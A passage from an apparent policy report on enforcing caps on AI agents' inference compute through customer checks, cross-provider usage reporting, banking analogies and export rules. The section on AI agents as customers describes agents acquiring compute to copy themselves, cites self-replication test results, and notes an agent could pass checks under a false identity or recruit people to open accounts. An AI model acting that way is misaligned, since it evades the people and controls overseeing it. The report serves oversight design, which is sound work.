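The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a KYC rule with a trigger of 100 H100s would not have covered any of them. Their combined compute use was also small. If each exchange produced 1,000 tokens, the campaign produced 16 billion in total, which the example agent would generate in about six minutes at Aguirre's cap.

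But 24,000 accounts could support a very large agent if each did more work. If each account ran one worker that wrote continuously, the accounts would together use about 5.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, five times the reporting threshold. With 19 workers per account, they would exceed the cap. A business might easily run 19 coding agents at once, so no single account would look unusual. For hosted models, a KYC trigger therefore has to apply to groups of accounts that seem to belong together, and a provider can identify those groups only by looking for fraud. Egan and Heim would make providers responsible for this, and providers already do some of it to enforce their terms of service.

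A US bill from October 2026 would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop guidance on distillation attacks of this kind (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Although the bill is not aimed at inference caps, better detection of fraudulent accounts would help enforce them too.

Unauthorised resale serves attackers as well as companies that want to copy a model. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported that attackers were combining automated tools with either cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. When access is resold, the developer's records show the account holder, who may have passed an identity check, but not the final user.

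Resale is often legitimate, and many businesses buy computing through a local partner or share one company account among hundreds of staff. A KYC rule could require authorised resellers to identify their large customers and produce the records on request, as the Commerce proposal did for foreign resellers. This would work for resellers that could lose their contracts if they didn't comply. Illicit resellers would first have to be detected, perhaps because their accounts are used from many places or at all hours, but a busy legitimate business can show a similar pattern.

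### Stolen credentials

An operator who uses stolen passwords or access keys appears to the provider as the victim, who may have passed every check. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described attackers using stolen cloud credentials to run hosted models, and estimated that this could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day.

Theft on that scale is serious for the victim but buys little compute relative to the cap. At $5 an hour per chip, $46,000 a day pays for about 380 B300s. At 34% utilization, these would run at less than a third of the reporting threshold. To reach the cap, an operator would need to keep about 350 victims paying that much, or $16 million a day in total. Most victims would notice the bill or hit a spending limit. But with a cap of 10^17 FLOP/s, one victim could pay for an agent above the limit.

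More paperwork at sign-up would not prevent this. A provider would do better to check who is using the account, require a second form of authentication for large orders, and alert the owner when spending jumps.

### AI agents as customers

AI agents can already order computing through the same software interfaces that people use. If an agent uses its operator's verified account, KYC works as usual, because the operator remains the customer. Even if the agent rents far more than anyone intended, the provider can identify and contact the operator.

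An agent might also open accounts by itself. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system could acquire computing power to copy itself, and they recommend that providers make sure every customer is a genuine legal entity. That would deny computing power to an agent with no person or company behind it, unless it could pass the checks under a false identity.

The UK AI Security Institute tested related abilities in *RepliBench* (2025), a set of simulated tasks that an AI would have to complete to spread on its own. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models could rent cloud servers but had difficulty passing know-your-customer checks. In December 2025, the institute reported that two newer models succeeded on more than 60% of its self-replication tests.

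The KYC result is more than a year and a half old and AI agents improve quickly, so a check that compares a photograph with a video call may be much weaker against current models. Checks that involve a person with legal liability, a bank account and a company with a history should hold up better, since an agent can't produce those just by generating convincing images and text. But an agent could hire someone to open an account or persuade someone to lend one. This is the familiar problem of nominee customers, except that one agent could approach thousands of people at once.

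### Privacy, cost and small customers

The obvious objection to KYC for compute is that KYC is expensive in banking. Egan and Heim cite estimates that financial companies spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They argue that compute KYC would be far cheaper because it would affect only a few very large customers, most of whom already give similar information to their banks. This is convincing if the checks apply only to customers renting 100 or more H100s, but much less so if the cap is so low that even customers renting a single chip must be checked.

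The Commerce Department's proposal set no minimum computing size for its identity checks, which left it open to this criticism. The trade group i2Coalition told the department in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that most of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. A web-hosting company with thousands of cheap accounts would have had to work out which customers were foreign, even though none of them could run a large agent. A size threshold would spare such companies almost all of that work.

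The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that good cybersecurity practice would prevent abuse of cloud services better than identity checks. That may be true of hacking, where a provider can look for suspicious behaviour. But an agent that exceeds an inference cap may be doing ordinary research that raises no suspicion. Its only violation is then its total speed, which nobody can calculate without knowing which accounts to add together.

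Privacy is a stronger objection, because a provider would hold home addresses and identity numbers for directors and owners, and a leak could harm them. Egan and Heim point out that the provider would not need to read anyone's code or data, and a high threshold for checks would exempt nearly all private individuals who rent computing. The provider could also delete the documents after verification and keep only the result, but investigators would then have less to compare when they suspected that two customers had the same owner.

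Companies that rent compute also have secrets to protect. Ramzanali notes that the three largest cloud companies, with about two thirds of the market, belong to corporate groups that also invest in their customers and compete with them. A form explaining why a customer needs 10,000 more chips could be valuable to such a competitor. The sample bill would forbid cloud companies from using private information about customers' computing for unrelated business decisions. This would be a sensible addition to any KYC rule.

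These checks will matter little if providers can ignore them. American regulators did not enforce bank reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After one bank paid a $500,000 penalty in 1985, both reporting and customers' attempts to avoid it increased sharply.

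## Adding up one customer's compute across providers

A provider that runs KYC checks knows who its customers are and how many chips they rent from it, but not what they rent elsewhere. An operator could give its real name to five providers and exceed an inference cap without any of them noticing. To catch this, somebody has to collect the providers' figures and add them up.

*Governing Through the Cloud* describes providers as record keepers, which would store information about customers and their chip use and hand it over when a law or an investigation required it. It also describes them as verifiers, which would check whether what customers tell them is true. The paper recommends a standard reporting format for all providers, so that nobody can evade the rules by splitting training or deployment across them. It also argues that the rules should cover companies that run AI in their own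 data centers. Otherwise, an operator could hide part of an agent by running that part on its own chips.

### What a report needs

| Item in the report | Why the total depends on it |
|---|---|
| identifier for the customer, its parent company and its beneficial owners | shows which rentals belong to the same operator |
| peak and average FLOP/s | sets limits on the operator's combined speed |
| time window | speeds add up only if they occur at the same time |
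| location of the chips | shows which country's cap applies |
| type and number of chips | allows conversion to one number format, and shows capacity as well as use |
| company that runs the chips | prevents double counting when a reseller and its supplier both report |

The identifier is the hardest item to get right. Egan and Heim suggest a tax number or its equivalent, but each subsidiary has its own number and each country has its own system. The Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code from the financial industry, works across borders and usually comes with a record of the parent company, but many companies don't have the code. The American ownership register is little help because in 2025 FinCEN exempted more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026). GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, found that six federal agencies with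 early access to the register made few searches from late 2024 to March 2026.

Owners' names can also produce false matches. A person who holds 25% of each of ten AI companies is a beneficial owner of all ten, even if the companies compete. A regulator should add rentals together only when the same person or company controls them, and treat a shared investor as a reason to ask questions.

Actual use is harder to report than capacity because it requires readings such as counts of the instructions each chip carries out. Power consumption is a rougher guide because it doesn't rise in proportion to speed.

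### Five providers and one operator

Suppose an operator splits an agent equally among five providers and runs it for eight hours a day at a total of 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, one and a half times Aguirre's cap. The operator leaves its chips idle the rest of the time.

| | Each provider | All five |
|---|---|---|
| H100s rented, at 34% utilization | 89,000 | 446,000 |
| Capacity (FLOP/s) | 8.8 × 10^19 | 4.4 × 10^20 |
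| Peak use (FLOP/s) | 3 × 10^19 | 1.5 × 10^20 |
| Daily average (FLOP/s) | 1 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^19 |

Every figure that a single provider sees is below the cap. A central body would find the breach as follows:

1. It replaces each customer's name with that of the company that controls it.
2. It converts all the figures to 16-bit FLOP/s and removes rentals that two companies have both reported.
3. It lines up the reports by clock hour.
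4. It adds up the operator's use in each hour.
5. If any total exceeds the cap, it asks the operator which workloads were connected.

The third step is necessary because daily figures only give a range:

sum of the averages ≤ highest combined speed ≤ sum of the peaks

Here the range is 5 × 10^19 to 1.5 × 10^20 FLOP/s, with the cap in between. A customer that ran the same five workloads at staggered hours, never more than two at once, would never exceed 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, but its daily reports would be identical to the first customer's. With hourly reports, the body could tell the two customers apart. If the 323 providers that SemiAnalysis tracks each reported hourly on ten customers, they would produce about 28 million entries a year, which is a small database.

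The next table shows what the body would calculate if something went wrong.

| Problem | Highest total found (FLOP/s) | Over the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.5 × 10^20 | yes |
| one provider does not report | 1.2 × 10^20 | yes |
| two providers do not report | 9 × 10^19 | no |
| two rentals appear under another owner | 9 × 10^19 and 6 × 10^19 | no |
| providers report only daily averages | 5 × 10^19 | no |
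| providers report capacity instead of use | 4.4 × 10^20 | yes, but misleading |

The last result is misleading because a customer with the same chips at 20% utilization would use only 8.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The customer would be within a cap on use, but its capacity would still be more than four times the cap. Companies have good reasons to leave chips idle, such as keeping a backup site in case a provider fails.

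Mismatched time windows cause subtler errors. In winter, Monday begins in Tokyo 14 hours before it does in New York, so two providers reporting Monday's usage in those local times would cover mostly different hours. All reports should therefore use the same time zone.

Pooled reports are much better at catching large breaches than small ones. If an agent runs at k times the cap, the body will notice as long as it can match more than 1/k of the agent's work to one operator. It would still notice an agent at ten times the cap if most providers failed to report, but an agent just over the cap could escape by hiding a small share of its work.

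### How American banks report cash

Banks have long had to add up a customer's transactions. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. The *Aggregation* section of the Code of Federal Regulations requires the bank to combine transactions at all its domestic branches, but only if it knows that they are by or for the same person. Deposits made at night or over a weekend count toward the next business day.

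Banks do not add up what a customer does at other banks. Someone who deposits $9,000 at each of five banks on the same day can move $45,000 without triggering a report. Congress responded in 1986 by making it a crime to split up transactions to evade the report, which is known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* covers structuring at "one or more domestic financial institutions" and helping someone else do it. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in a year.

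The offence also covers splitting over time. According to FinCEN, a bank does not have to combine deposits of $9,900 made on different days, but a customer who spaced them out to avoid a report has still committed structuring. But FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, warns against assuming that deposits of $9,900 on a Monday and a Wednesday are structuring. The bank should first look into the customer's history and the nature of the transactions.

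In 1994, the Supreme Court ruled in *Ratzlaf v. United States* that prosecutors had to prove a defendant not only meant to avoid the report but also knew structuring was illegal. Prosecutors lost many pending cases as a result, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, and Congress removed the knowledge requirement later that year.

Banks must also file suspicious activity reports when they suspect certain crimes, including structuring. These reports depend on a bank's judgment, so they can cover splitting that never adds up to $10,000 in a day at any one bank.

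Finally, Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows banks that have registered with FinCEN to share information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing with other registered institutions, and protects them from lawsuits for doing so. Taking part is voluntary. Under a related program, investigators can ask banks across the country, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a particular suspect.

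### How well the banking system works

The best evidence comes from GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), which found that banks and other businesses filed about 167 million cash reports in the ten years to September 2023. Investigators opened only 5.4% of them through FinCEN's system, although some agencies also use their own copies. Most of the unopened reports probably describe ordinary businesses that take a lot of cash, such as grocery stores, restaurants and gas stations.

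Investigators still value the reports. GAO estimated from a survey that 96% of the law enforcement agencies with direct access used them and 91% considered them important. But investigators mainly use them to look up people already under investigation. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began about 35 cases a year from cash reports between 2020 and 2022, while businesses filed roughly 18 million a year. In IRS figures for 2025, which cover all types of bank filings, almost 89% of its criminal investigations involved a main suspect with at least one filing, but only 11.7% began with a filing.

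Neither set of figures measures how much structuring goes undetected. Only about 13% of agencies track how they use cash reports, and very few of those record outcomes such as convictions. Investigators told GAO that the reports also work indirectly, because criminals who try to avoid them attract suspicion in other ways.

Financial institutions reported suspected structuring more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023. GAO does not estimate how many of these suspicions were correct, but mistakes can do serious harm. In 2017, the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration examined a sample of cases in which the IRS had seized money for structuring. In about nine out of ten, the money appeared to come from a lawful source. Some of the owners may still have broken the law, since structuring lawfully earned money is also a crime.

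The rules also create unnecessary work. One large bank records who is making any cash transaction of $500 or more, in case later transactions take the day's total past $10,000. Banks may exempt some low-risk customers, but representatives of large and regional banks told GAO that exempting them takes more time and money than filing the reports.

### Which parts would work for compute

A bank must combine transactions at all its branches, and cloud providers could easily adopt a similar rule. A compute law should go further and require a provider to make reasonable efforts to find related accounts. If the duty applied only to connections a provider already knew about, the provider would benefit from not looking.

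Regulators would also have to combine figures from different providers, which the cash rules do not require. This is more practical for compute than for cash because far fewer customers are large enough to matter. It will become less practical if the reporting threshold stays the same while chips get faster. The $10,000 cash threshold has not changed since 1972. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation, to about $72,880 in 2023, would have cut the number of reports by at least 90%.

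A compute-structuring offence could punish anyone who split computing among providers to evade an inference cap or a reporting duty, and anyone who knowingly helped, such as a reseller or nominee. It would close the loophole in a cap that measures each cluster separately.

It would be harder to prove that a customer split its compute to stay under a threshold than to prove the same about cash deposits. Five deposits of $9,000 in one day have few innocent explanations, but a company may rent from five clouds to get lower prices, different chips or protection against outages, or because one provider doesn't have enough chips. Prosecutors would need better evidence, such as internal messages, shell companies with no other business, or contracts that change whenever the threshold does.

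A compute law could also require proof that the defendant knew splitting was illegal, as *Ratzlaf* did for splitting cash transactions. This would protect honest engineers who had never heard of the rule, and it would make prosecution only slightly harder, because anyone renting tens of thousands of chips has lawyers.

Suspicious activity reports transfer less well from banking to cloud computing. A provider that is penalized for missing a suspicious customer, but not for reporting an innocent one, will report almost everyone who uses a second cloud. Clear criteria for reporting would help, such as an unexplained link between two customers who claim to be unrelated.

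### Three ways to pool the figures

Providers could report to a central register, exchange information directly, or match customers through encrypted identifiers.

| | Who sees where a customer rents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Central register | one public body | a leak could expose every large customer |
| Direct exchange | competing providers | risk of collusion |
| Encrypted matching | possibly nobody | a mistyped identifier hides a match |

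A central register is the simplest way to add up one customer's compute across providers. Seferis and Fist consider this kind of reporting technically easy and think the main obstacles are political and legislative. The coded identifiers they suggest would protect small customers better than large ones, because anyone in the industry could probably identify a customer renting 198,000 H100s.

Direct exchange doesn't require a new public body, but 323 providers form about 52,000 pairs that might need to share information. It also raises antitrust problems. If competitors know what each customer buys and from whom, they can more easily fix prices or agree not to compete for one another's customers.

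Egan and Heim find some encouragement in cybersecurity, where American antitrust authorities have said that a well-designed scheme for sharing information about threats is unlikely to break the law. But those schemes share information about attackers, whereas compute reports would describe the providers' most valuable customers. Egan and Heim therefore recommend official guidance on what providers may share, and mention statutory protection as another option. A law that required providers to report to a regulator, and barred the regulator from sharing the figures with competitors, would avoid most of the antitrust problem.

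Encrypted matching could reveal less. Egan and Heim mention *private set intersection*, a method for finding the entries two lists share without revealing the others. In one version, each provider scrambles its customers' identifiers with a secret key, then the providers swap lists and scramble each other's entries again. The order of scrambling doesn't change the result, so a customer on both lists ends up with the same code on each. Scrambling once with a public formula would be unsafe, because anyone could apply the formula to every registered company number and compare the results.

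This finds shared customers but does not add up their compute. To get a total, each provider could split its figure for a customer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it, and send one to each of two independent bodies. A provider reporting 30 units might send 72 to one body and −42 to the other. Each body would add up the numbers it received for that customer, and only the sum of the two totals would show the customer's overall use. Neither body could work out what any single provider had reported unless the two colluded.

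However, the codes match only if the identifiers are identical. "Example Ltd" and "Example Limited" would produce unrelated codes, whereas a person reading a central register would notice the similarity. Encrypted matching also doesn't expose a shell company whose owner has lied. For a domestic cap, a central register with strict limits on access is probably better. Encrypted matching would be more useful between governments that don't trust each other with their companies' secrets.

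All of these systems need privacy rules. *Governing Through the Cloud* points out that laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect individuals' data much more strictly than companies' data. Beneficial owners are individuals, so a register could store a code for each owner and leave the identity documents with the provider. The paper also suggests giving regulators only general usage figures by default and keeping detailed records confidential unless an investigation or court case requires them.

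### Why using several clouds proves little

Large AI developers commonly rent computing from several providers. Anthropic, for example, has used both Amazon's and Google's clouds for years, and agreed in November 2025 to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Using several providers gives a developer more chips and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

Suppose 1,000 customers are large enough to appear in the reports, and two of them are secretly running divided agents above the cap. Both must use several providers. If 40% of the other 998 also do, a regulator that investigated every customer with several providers would have

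2 + 0.4 × 998 ≈ 401 suspects

The test flags every evader, but it does little to narrow the search. Only one in 200 flagged customers would be evading the cap, compared with one in 500 of all customers.

Adding up each customer's computing across providers narrows the list of suspects much further. If 20 lawful companies also have totals above the cap, because they train models or serve millions of unrelated users, the regulator has 22 suspects, two of them guilty. If another check cleared nine out of ten lawful companies and no evaders, four suspects would remain, two of them guilty. These numbers are invented, but in practice the regulator should start with the total and use the number of providers only as a minor clue.

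The same 20 companies would exceed the cap in almost every report. Exempting them, as banks can exempt companies listed on the main stock exchanges, would be a mistake because the largest AI companies are the most able to run an oversized agent, and their legitimate work would help conceal it. The regulator would do better to keep a permanent file on each company and investigate changes.

### Making operators declare their own totals

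A regulator could require each operator to declare how much computing it uses and where, and which workloads belong to the same agent, instead of working all of this out from provider reports. Aguirre's scheme already includes quarterly estimates from developers, and provider reports could be used to check them. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes a similar arrangement for training, in which a developer declares its computing and the provider checks the declaration against actual use. The paper compares this to selective tax audits.

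Tax authorities have long relied on this combination. According to official US estimates, taxpayers fail to report about 55% of income when third parties tell the authorities little or nothing about it, compared with about 6% of income that third parties report but don't withhold tax from, such as dividends. AI companies may behave differently from individual taxpayers, but the gap suggests that declarations are far more reliable when someone else reports the same figures.

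Declarations would ease several of the earlier problems. If the operator in the example declared only three of its five providers, the regulator could spot that the reports from the other two had no matching declaration, even without knowing how the five rentals were connected. An operator hiding behind shell companies would need each one to declare falsely that it had no connected workloads elsewhere. Prosecutors could then charge the operator with making a false declaration without having to prove why it divided the agent.

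The operator is also the only party certain to know which workloads contribute to the same results. A large AI company could explain once how its services are separated and then report only changes.

For this to work, the reporting threshold would have to be lower for providers than for operators. Suppose operators had to declare a total above 10^18 FLOP/s, while providers had to report any customer renting more than 10^17, or about 100 H100s. An operator that divided its agent into 201 shares would then appear in 201 provider reports. If the two thresholds were the same, an operator could keep every share below the threshold, and no provider report would reveal that it had failed to declare its total.

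The check fails if the provider wants to protect the operator. Many leading AI developers run their own data centers or have close financial ties to their cloud providers, and both sides may profit from a false report. *Governing Through the Cloud* recommends whistleblower schemes and closer outside scrutiny for these companies. It also raises the possibility of licensing providers and limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude. If an operator owns all its chips, no independent provider can contradict its declaration, so a regulator would have to inspect the data center or the chips.

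## Countries without caps and laws that reach across borders

Registers and declarations work only on companies that a government can compel to report. A provider in a country without an inference cap may have no duty to tell anyone what its customers are running, and an operator can choose that country for this reason. To prevent this, a government would have to apply its cap to some computing abroad, and it would need a legal basis to do so.

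### Five grounds for applying a cap

Lawyers call a ground for applying a country's law a jurisdictional hook. A cap could use any of five hooks: where the chips are, where the provider is headquartered, where the operator or its parent company is headquartered, where people use the agent's outputs, and who made the chips.

Suppose country A adopts Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s, while countries B and C have no cap. An agent runs at twice the cap, with its computation split equally among the three countries. The operator is a company from A that sells the agent's work there. A provider from A owns the data centers in A and B, and a local company owns the one in C. All the chips come from a manufacturer in A.

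| Hook | Shares A can reach | Combined speed (FLOP/s) | How the operator could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| location of the chips | the one in A | 6.7 × 10^19 | no need, since this is below the cap |
| provider's headquarters | those in A and B | 1.3 × 10^20 | rent from a provider based elsewhere |
| operator's or parent's headquarters | all three | 2 × 10^20 | move the headquarters |
| place where people use the outputs | all three | 2 × 10^20 | use or sell the results elsewhere |
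| maker of the chips | all three | 2 × 10^20 | run part of the agent on other chips |

The table assumes that A counts only the computing it can regulate. Under the causal-graph definition, A could also count computing abroad, and forbid anyone to run a share of an agent on its territory if the agent's worldwide total exceeds the cap. But the operator could then move that share abroad, and A would have no data center to shut down.

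The wider hooks also have a practical limit, because A's officials can't search a data center in C without C's consent. They have to put pressure on the operator through something within their reach, such as its bank accounts, its sales in A or its supply of new chips.

Governments already use each of these hooks for other purposes. Singapore controls what companies build on its territory. It stopped approving new data centers in 2019, and since 2022 it has awarded limited new capacity to applicants, based largely on energy efficiency and economic value. Those criteria do not limit how fast an AI agent may run, but a government that already decides who may build data centers could make an inference cap a condition of approval.

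The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal demand, even if they store the data abroad. A cap could likewise apply to a country's providers wherever they operate. If the United States imposed such a cap, it would cover a lot of computing, but it would also give foreign competitors an advantage with any customer who disliked the cap.

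The EU's AI Act applies to companies outside the EU when people in the EU use what their AI systems produce. Fines for many breaches can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which is a serious threat to a company with European customers. The Act is much less useful against an agent that does research for its owner, because the results might reach Europe only as a new drug or a better chip, and nobody can tell from a drug how many FLOP/s went into finding it.

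A government could also enforce a cap through the company that developed the model. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models in 2026. A developer that controls its weights can refuse to run them for an operator above the cap, but nobody can do this once the weights are public.

The closest existing precedent for a cross-border cap is a US export rule of November 2026. It is based on the two remaining grounds for jurisdiction, the operator's parent company and the maker of the chips. A rental in Norway illustrates the gap the rule was meant to close.

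### ByteDance's chips in Norway

Nscale, a British cloud company, rented 2,304 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway to ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. ByteDance brought in nearly 75% of Nscale's sales in 2025, according to Dina (2026), *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO*, which cites the *Financial Times*. The contract was with a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, Spring (SG) Pte Ltd, according to Morales (2026), *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*. Nscale did not name ByteDance in its filing for a US stock-market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer.

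The chips were in Norway, the provider was British, the customer was Singaporean, its parent was Chinese and the chip designer was American. Any of those five countries could have claimed some authority over the deal, but none appears to have had a rule against it.

American export controls restricted sales of such chips to Chinese-owned companies. But in January 2009, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity through a cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A customer who rents a chip this way sends in work and receives results, while the chip stays where it is.

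*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, still described such rentals as "perfectly legal" in May 2026, even in data centers inside the United States. ByteDance's rental was therefore probably lawful when Nscale agreed to it. Some doubt remains because BIS now makes claims about the legal status of earlier data centers that served Chinese-owned companies. Morrison Foerster considers those claims significant but open to challenge.

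Other companies have made similar arrangements. Tan also describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200, through a data center in Indonesia. Tencent, another Chinese company, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese provider for 15,000 B200s, which have a combined nominal speed of about a third of Aguirre's cap.

The smaller deals look more significant for inference than for training. Some analysts play them down because 2,300 Blackwell chips can adapt a frontier model but are far too few to train a new one. At 34% utilization, though, ByteDance's 2,304 chips could run about 8,000 of the example workers, each writing 100 tokens a second. That is eight times as many agents as worked on Anthropic's November proof.

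### What the US rule requires

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule, took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips with "knowledge" that they will go to a data center that supplies a significant volume of computing to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoes cover more than 20 countries, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

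A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of chip capacity. In H100s, which score 15,824 each, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

It is also about 333 B200s. Their combined nominal speed on 16-bit numbers is 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s. That is 1/133 of the cap and three quarters of Aguirre's reporting threshold, which applies to computing capacity rather than use.

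The parent test prevents companies from avoiding the rule simply by renting through a foreign subsidiary. ByteDance's rental comes to about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the threshold, and the contract with a Singaporean subsidiary would make no difference because the ultimate parent is in China. Data centers and exporters have to investigate direct and indirect ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security set similar conditions for particular chip licences in January 2026. Applicants had to list remote users who were located in China, Russia or six other places, or whose ultimate parent was, and the chips' recipients had to screen remote users.

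US export law defines "knowledge" broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A provider could therefore be liable if it ignored obvious signs of Chinese ownership, but probably not if it asked sensible questions and was convincingly deceived.

American export controls also apply to a chip after its first sale. If a data center starts serving a Chinese-owned customer above the threshold years later, the company making the change needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Morrison Foerster says that a covered American chip remains subject to the rule when it is installed in a foreign-made server. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk losing access to future exports.

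There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The rental might not need a licence if ByteDance used the Norwegian chips to recommend videos, but it would if ByteDance used them to run a large language model. The provider would have to know how the customer was using the chips, so enforcing the exception brings back the problem of classifying workloads.

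The rule does not cap inference. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides on licence applications case by case, and a licensed Chinese company can run one enormous agent. An operator from France or Brazil can do the same without such a licence, as long as it has no parent in a listed country. But BIS cites running advanced models, as well as training them, as a reason for the rule.

The United States has authority because of the chips, and it decides when to use that authority based on the customer's parent company. A capping country that made AI chips could claim authority the same way but apply it according to a speed limit instead of the customer's parent. A supplier would then need a licence if it knew the chips would serve an agent above the cap.

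### Linked data centers

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's aim as stopping companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. A customer might try to get around the rule itself by splitting its rental. The rule covers some forms of splitting, since the 12,000,000 TPP can be at one data center or across several "linked data centers".

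In Morrison Foerster's account of the definition, two facilities are linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single whole, and digital links are enough. For example, WhiteFibre's Continuum service connects two data centres 83 kilometres apart over leased optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster, according to *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026). If a Chinese-owned company rented 500 H100s at each site, all 1,000 would count together and exceed the threshold.

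Suppose instead that the same company divided its agent among five unrelated providers, renting 500 H100s from each, with only its own software connecting them. The data centers would share no storage or management, and each provider would see one tenant exchanging a little text with the outside world. On the most natural reading, the data centers are not linked and the rule doesn't add them up, because the definition concerns facilities that operate as a whole, which five competing companies' data centers do not. A prosecutor could still argue that the tenant's software balances work among the sites, and that digital links are all the rule requires.

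The knowledge requirement further weakens the prosecutor's argument. Even if the sites counted as linked, each provider would know about 500 chips and have no reason to know about the other 2,000.

The gap is large enough to matter for an inference cap. If each of the 323 providers that SemiAnalysis tracks rented just under the threshold to one Chinese operator at a single site, the operator would have about 245,000 H100-equivalents. At 34% utilization, these chips would run at 8.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, or about four fifths of Aguirre's cap. Providers with several unlinked sites could supply more. An agent running at twice the cap would need rentals of this size at 785 sites.

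These figures assume that the threshold applies separately to each customer. BIS refers in some places to computing for "an entity" and in others to computing for "companies". If a data center has to combine the computing used by all its customers from the listed countries, an operator could get less computing from each site, since other tenants would use part of the allowance.

A cap could cover use split across providers by counting everything a customer and its affiliates rent and requiring the customer to declare the total to each provider.

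### Objections and pending bills

BIS issued the rule without first asking for public comments, but is accepting them until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster identifies the threshold and the method of adding up sites as key issues for industry to raise. It also advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest. This is sensible advice, but it shows how a test based on links between data centers can encourage providers to remove the links instead of reducing the computing.

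Most of the wider objections had already been raised against earlier proposals. Tan reports that the work of checking users would fall mainly on providers, raising their costs, and that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is already stretched by enforcing controls on physical chips. Foreign governments dislike American rules for data centers on their soil, which make them lose revenue and business relationships. China may also retaliate. After the United States extended export controls to majority-owned subsidiaries of listed companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, which American defence companies need for magnets. BIS (2025) then suspended the subsidiary rule for a year. The suspension ends on 9 November 2026 unless it is extended.

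That episode is directly relevant to caps that apply based on where a company's parent is headquartered. The subsidiary rule was a fairly ordinary way to stop companies from using affiliates to evade restrictions, and a dispute over minerals was enough to get it suspended.

BIS's export controls also leave a gap at home, because selling a chip to a data center inside the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. A Chinese company that can no longer rent chips in Norway might try to rent them in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act would cover both cases by treating remote access as an export. BIS could then require providers in the United States or abroad to verify their customers, and penalize those that don't. The House passed a version in 2024 that stalled in the Senate, and had passed a revised one by May 2026, but the bill appears not to have become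 law.

Even if it did, it would give BIS power over foreign customers' access to computing but would not set a speed limit. An American operator would still be free to run some of its agents in Virginia and the rest in Norway, and have them work together.

American policy has not consistently moved towards tighter control, either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* notes that in January 2026, Congress showed new interest in restricting cloud access, while new licences reopened sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. In July, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies there access to advanced chips without a licence. A licence is a convenient place to attach conditions, so without one, a cap would need another way to bind those buyers.

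### Where the chips are

How much a territorial cap achieves depends on how many AI chips sit in the countries that adopt it. Nobody publishes a complete count by country. The best available figures are for electricity, and they include data centers that host websites, store files and do other ordinary work. IDCA's *Global Data Center Report (2026)* (2026), from an industry body, gives these estimates:

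| Country | Data center power use (billion watts, GW) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 29.2 | 43% |
| China | 8.5 | 13% |
| Germany | 5.5 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 2.0 | 3% |
| Japan | 1.7 | 3% |
| all others | 20.8 | 31% |

AI chips are probably more concentrated than this. In a 2025 survey of AI supercomputers, the research group Epoch AI found about 75% of the computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's total, and it was most likely to miss secretive or smaller clusters.

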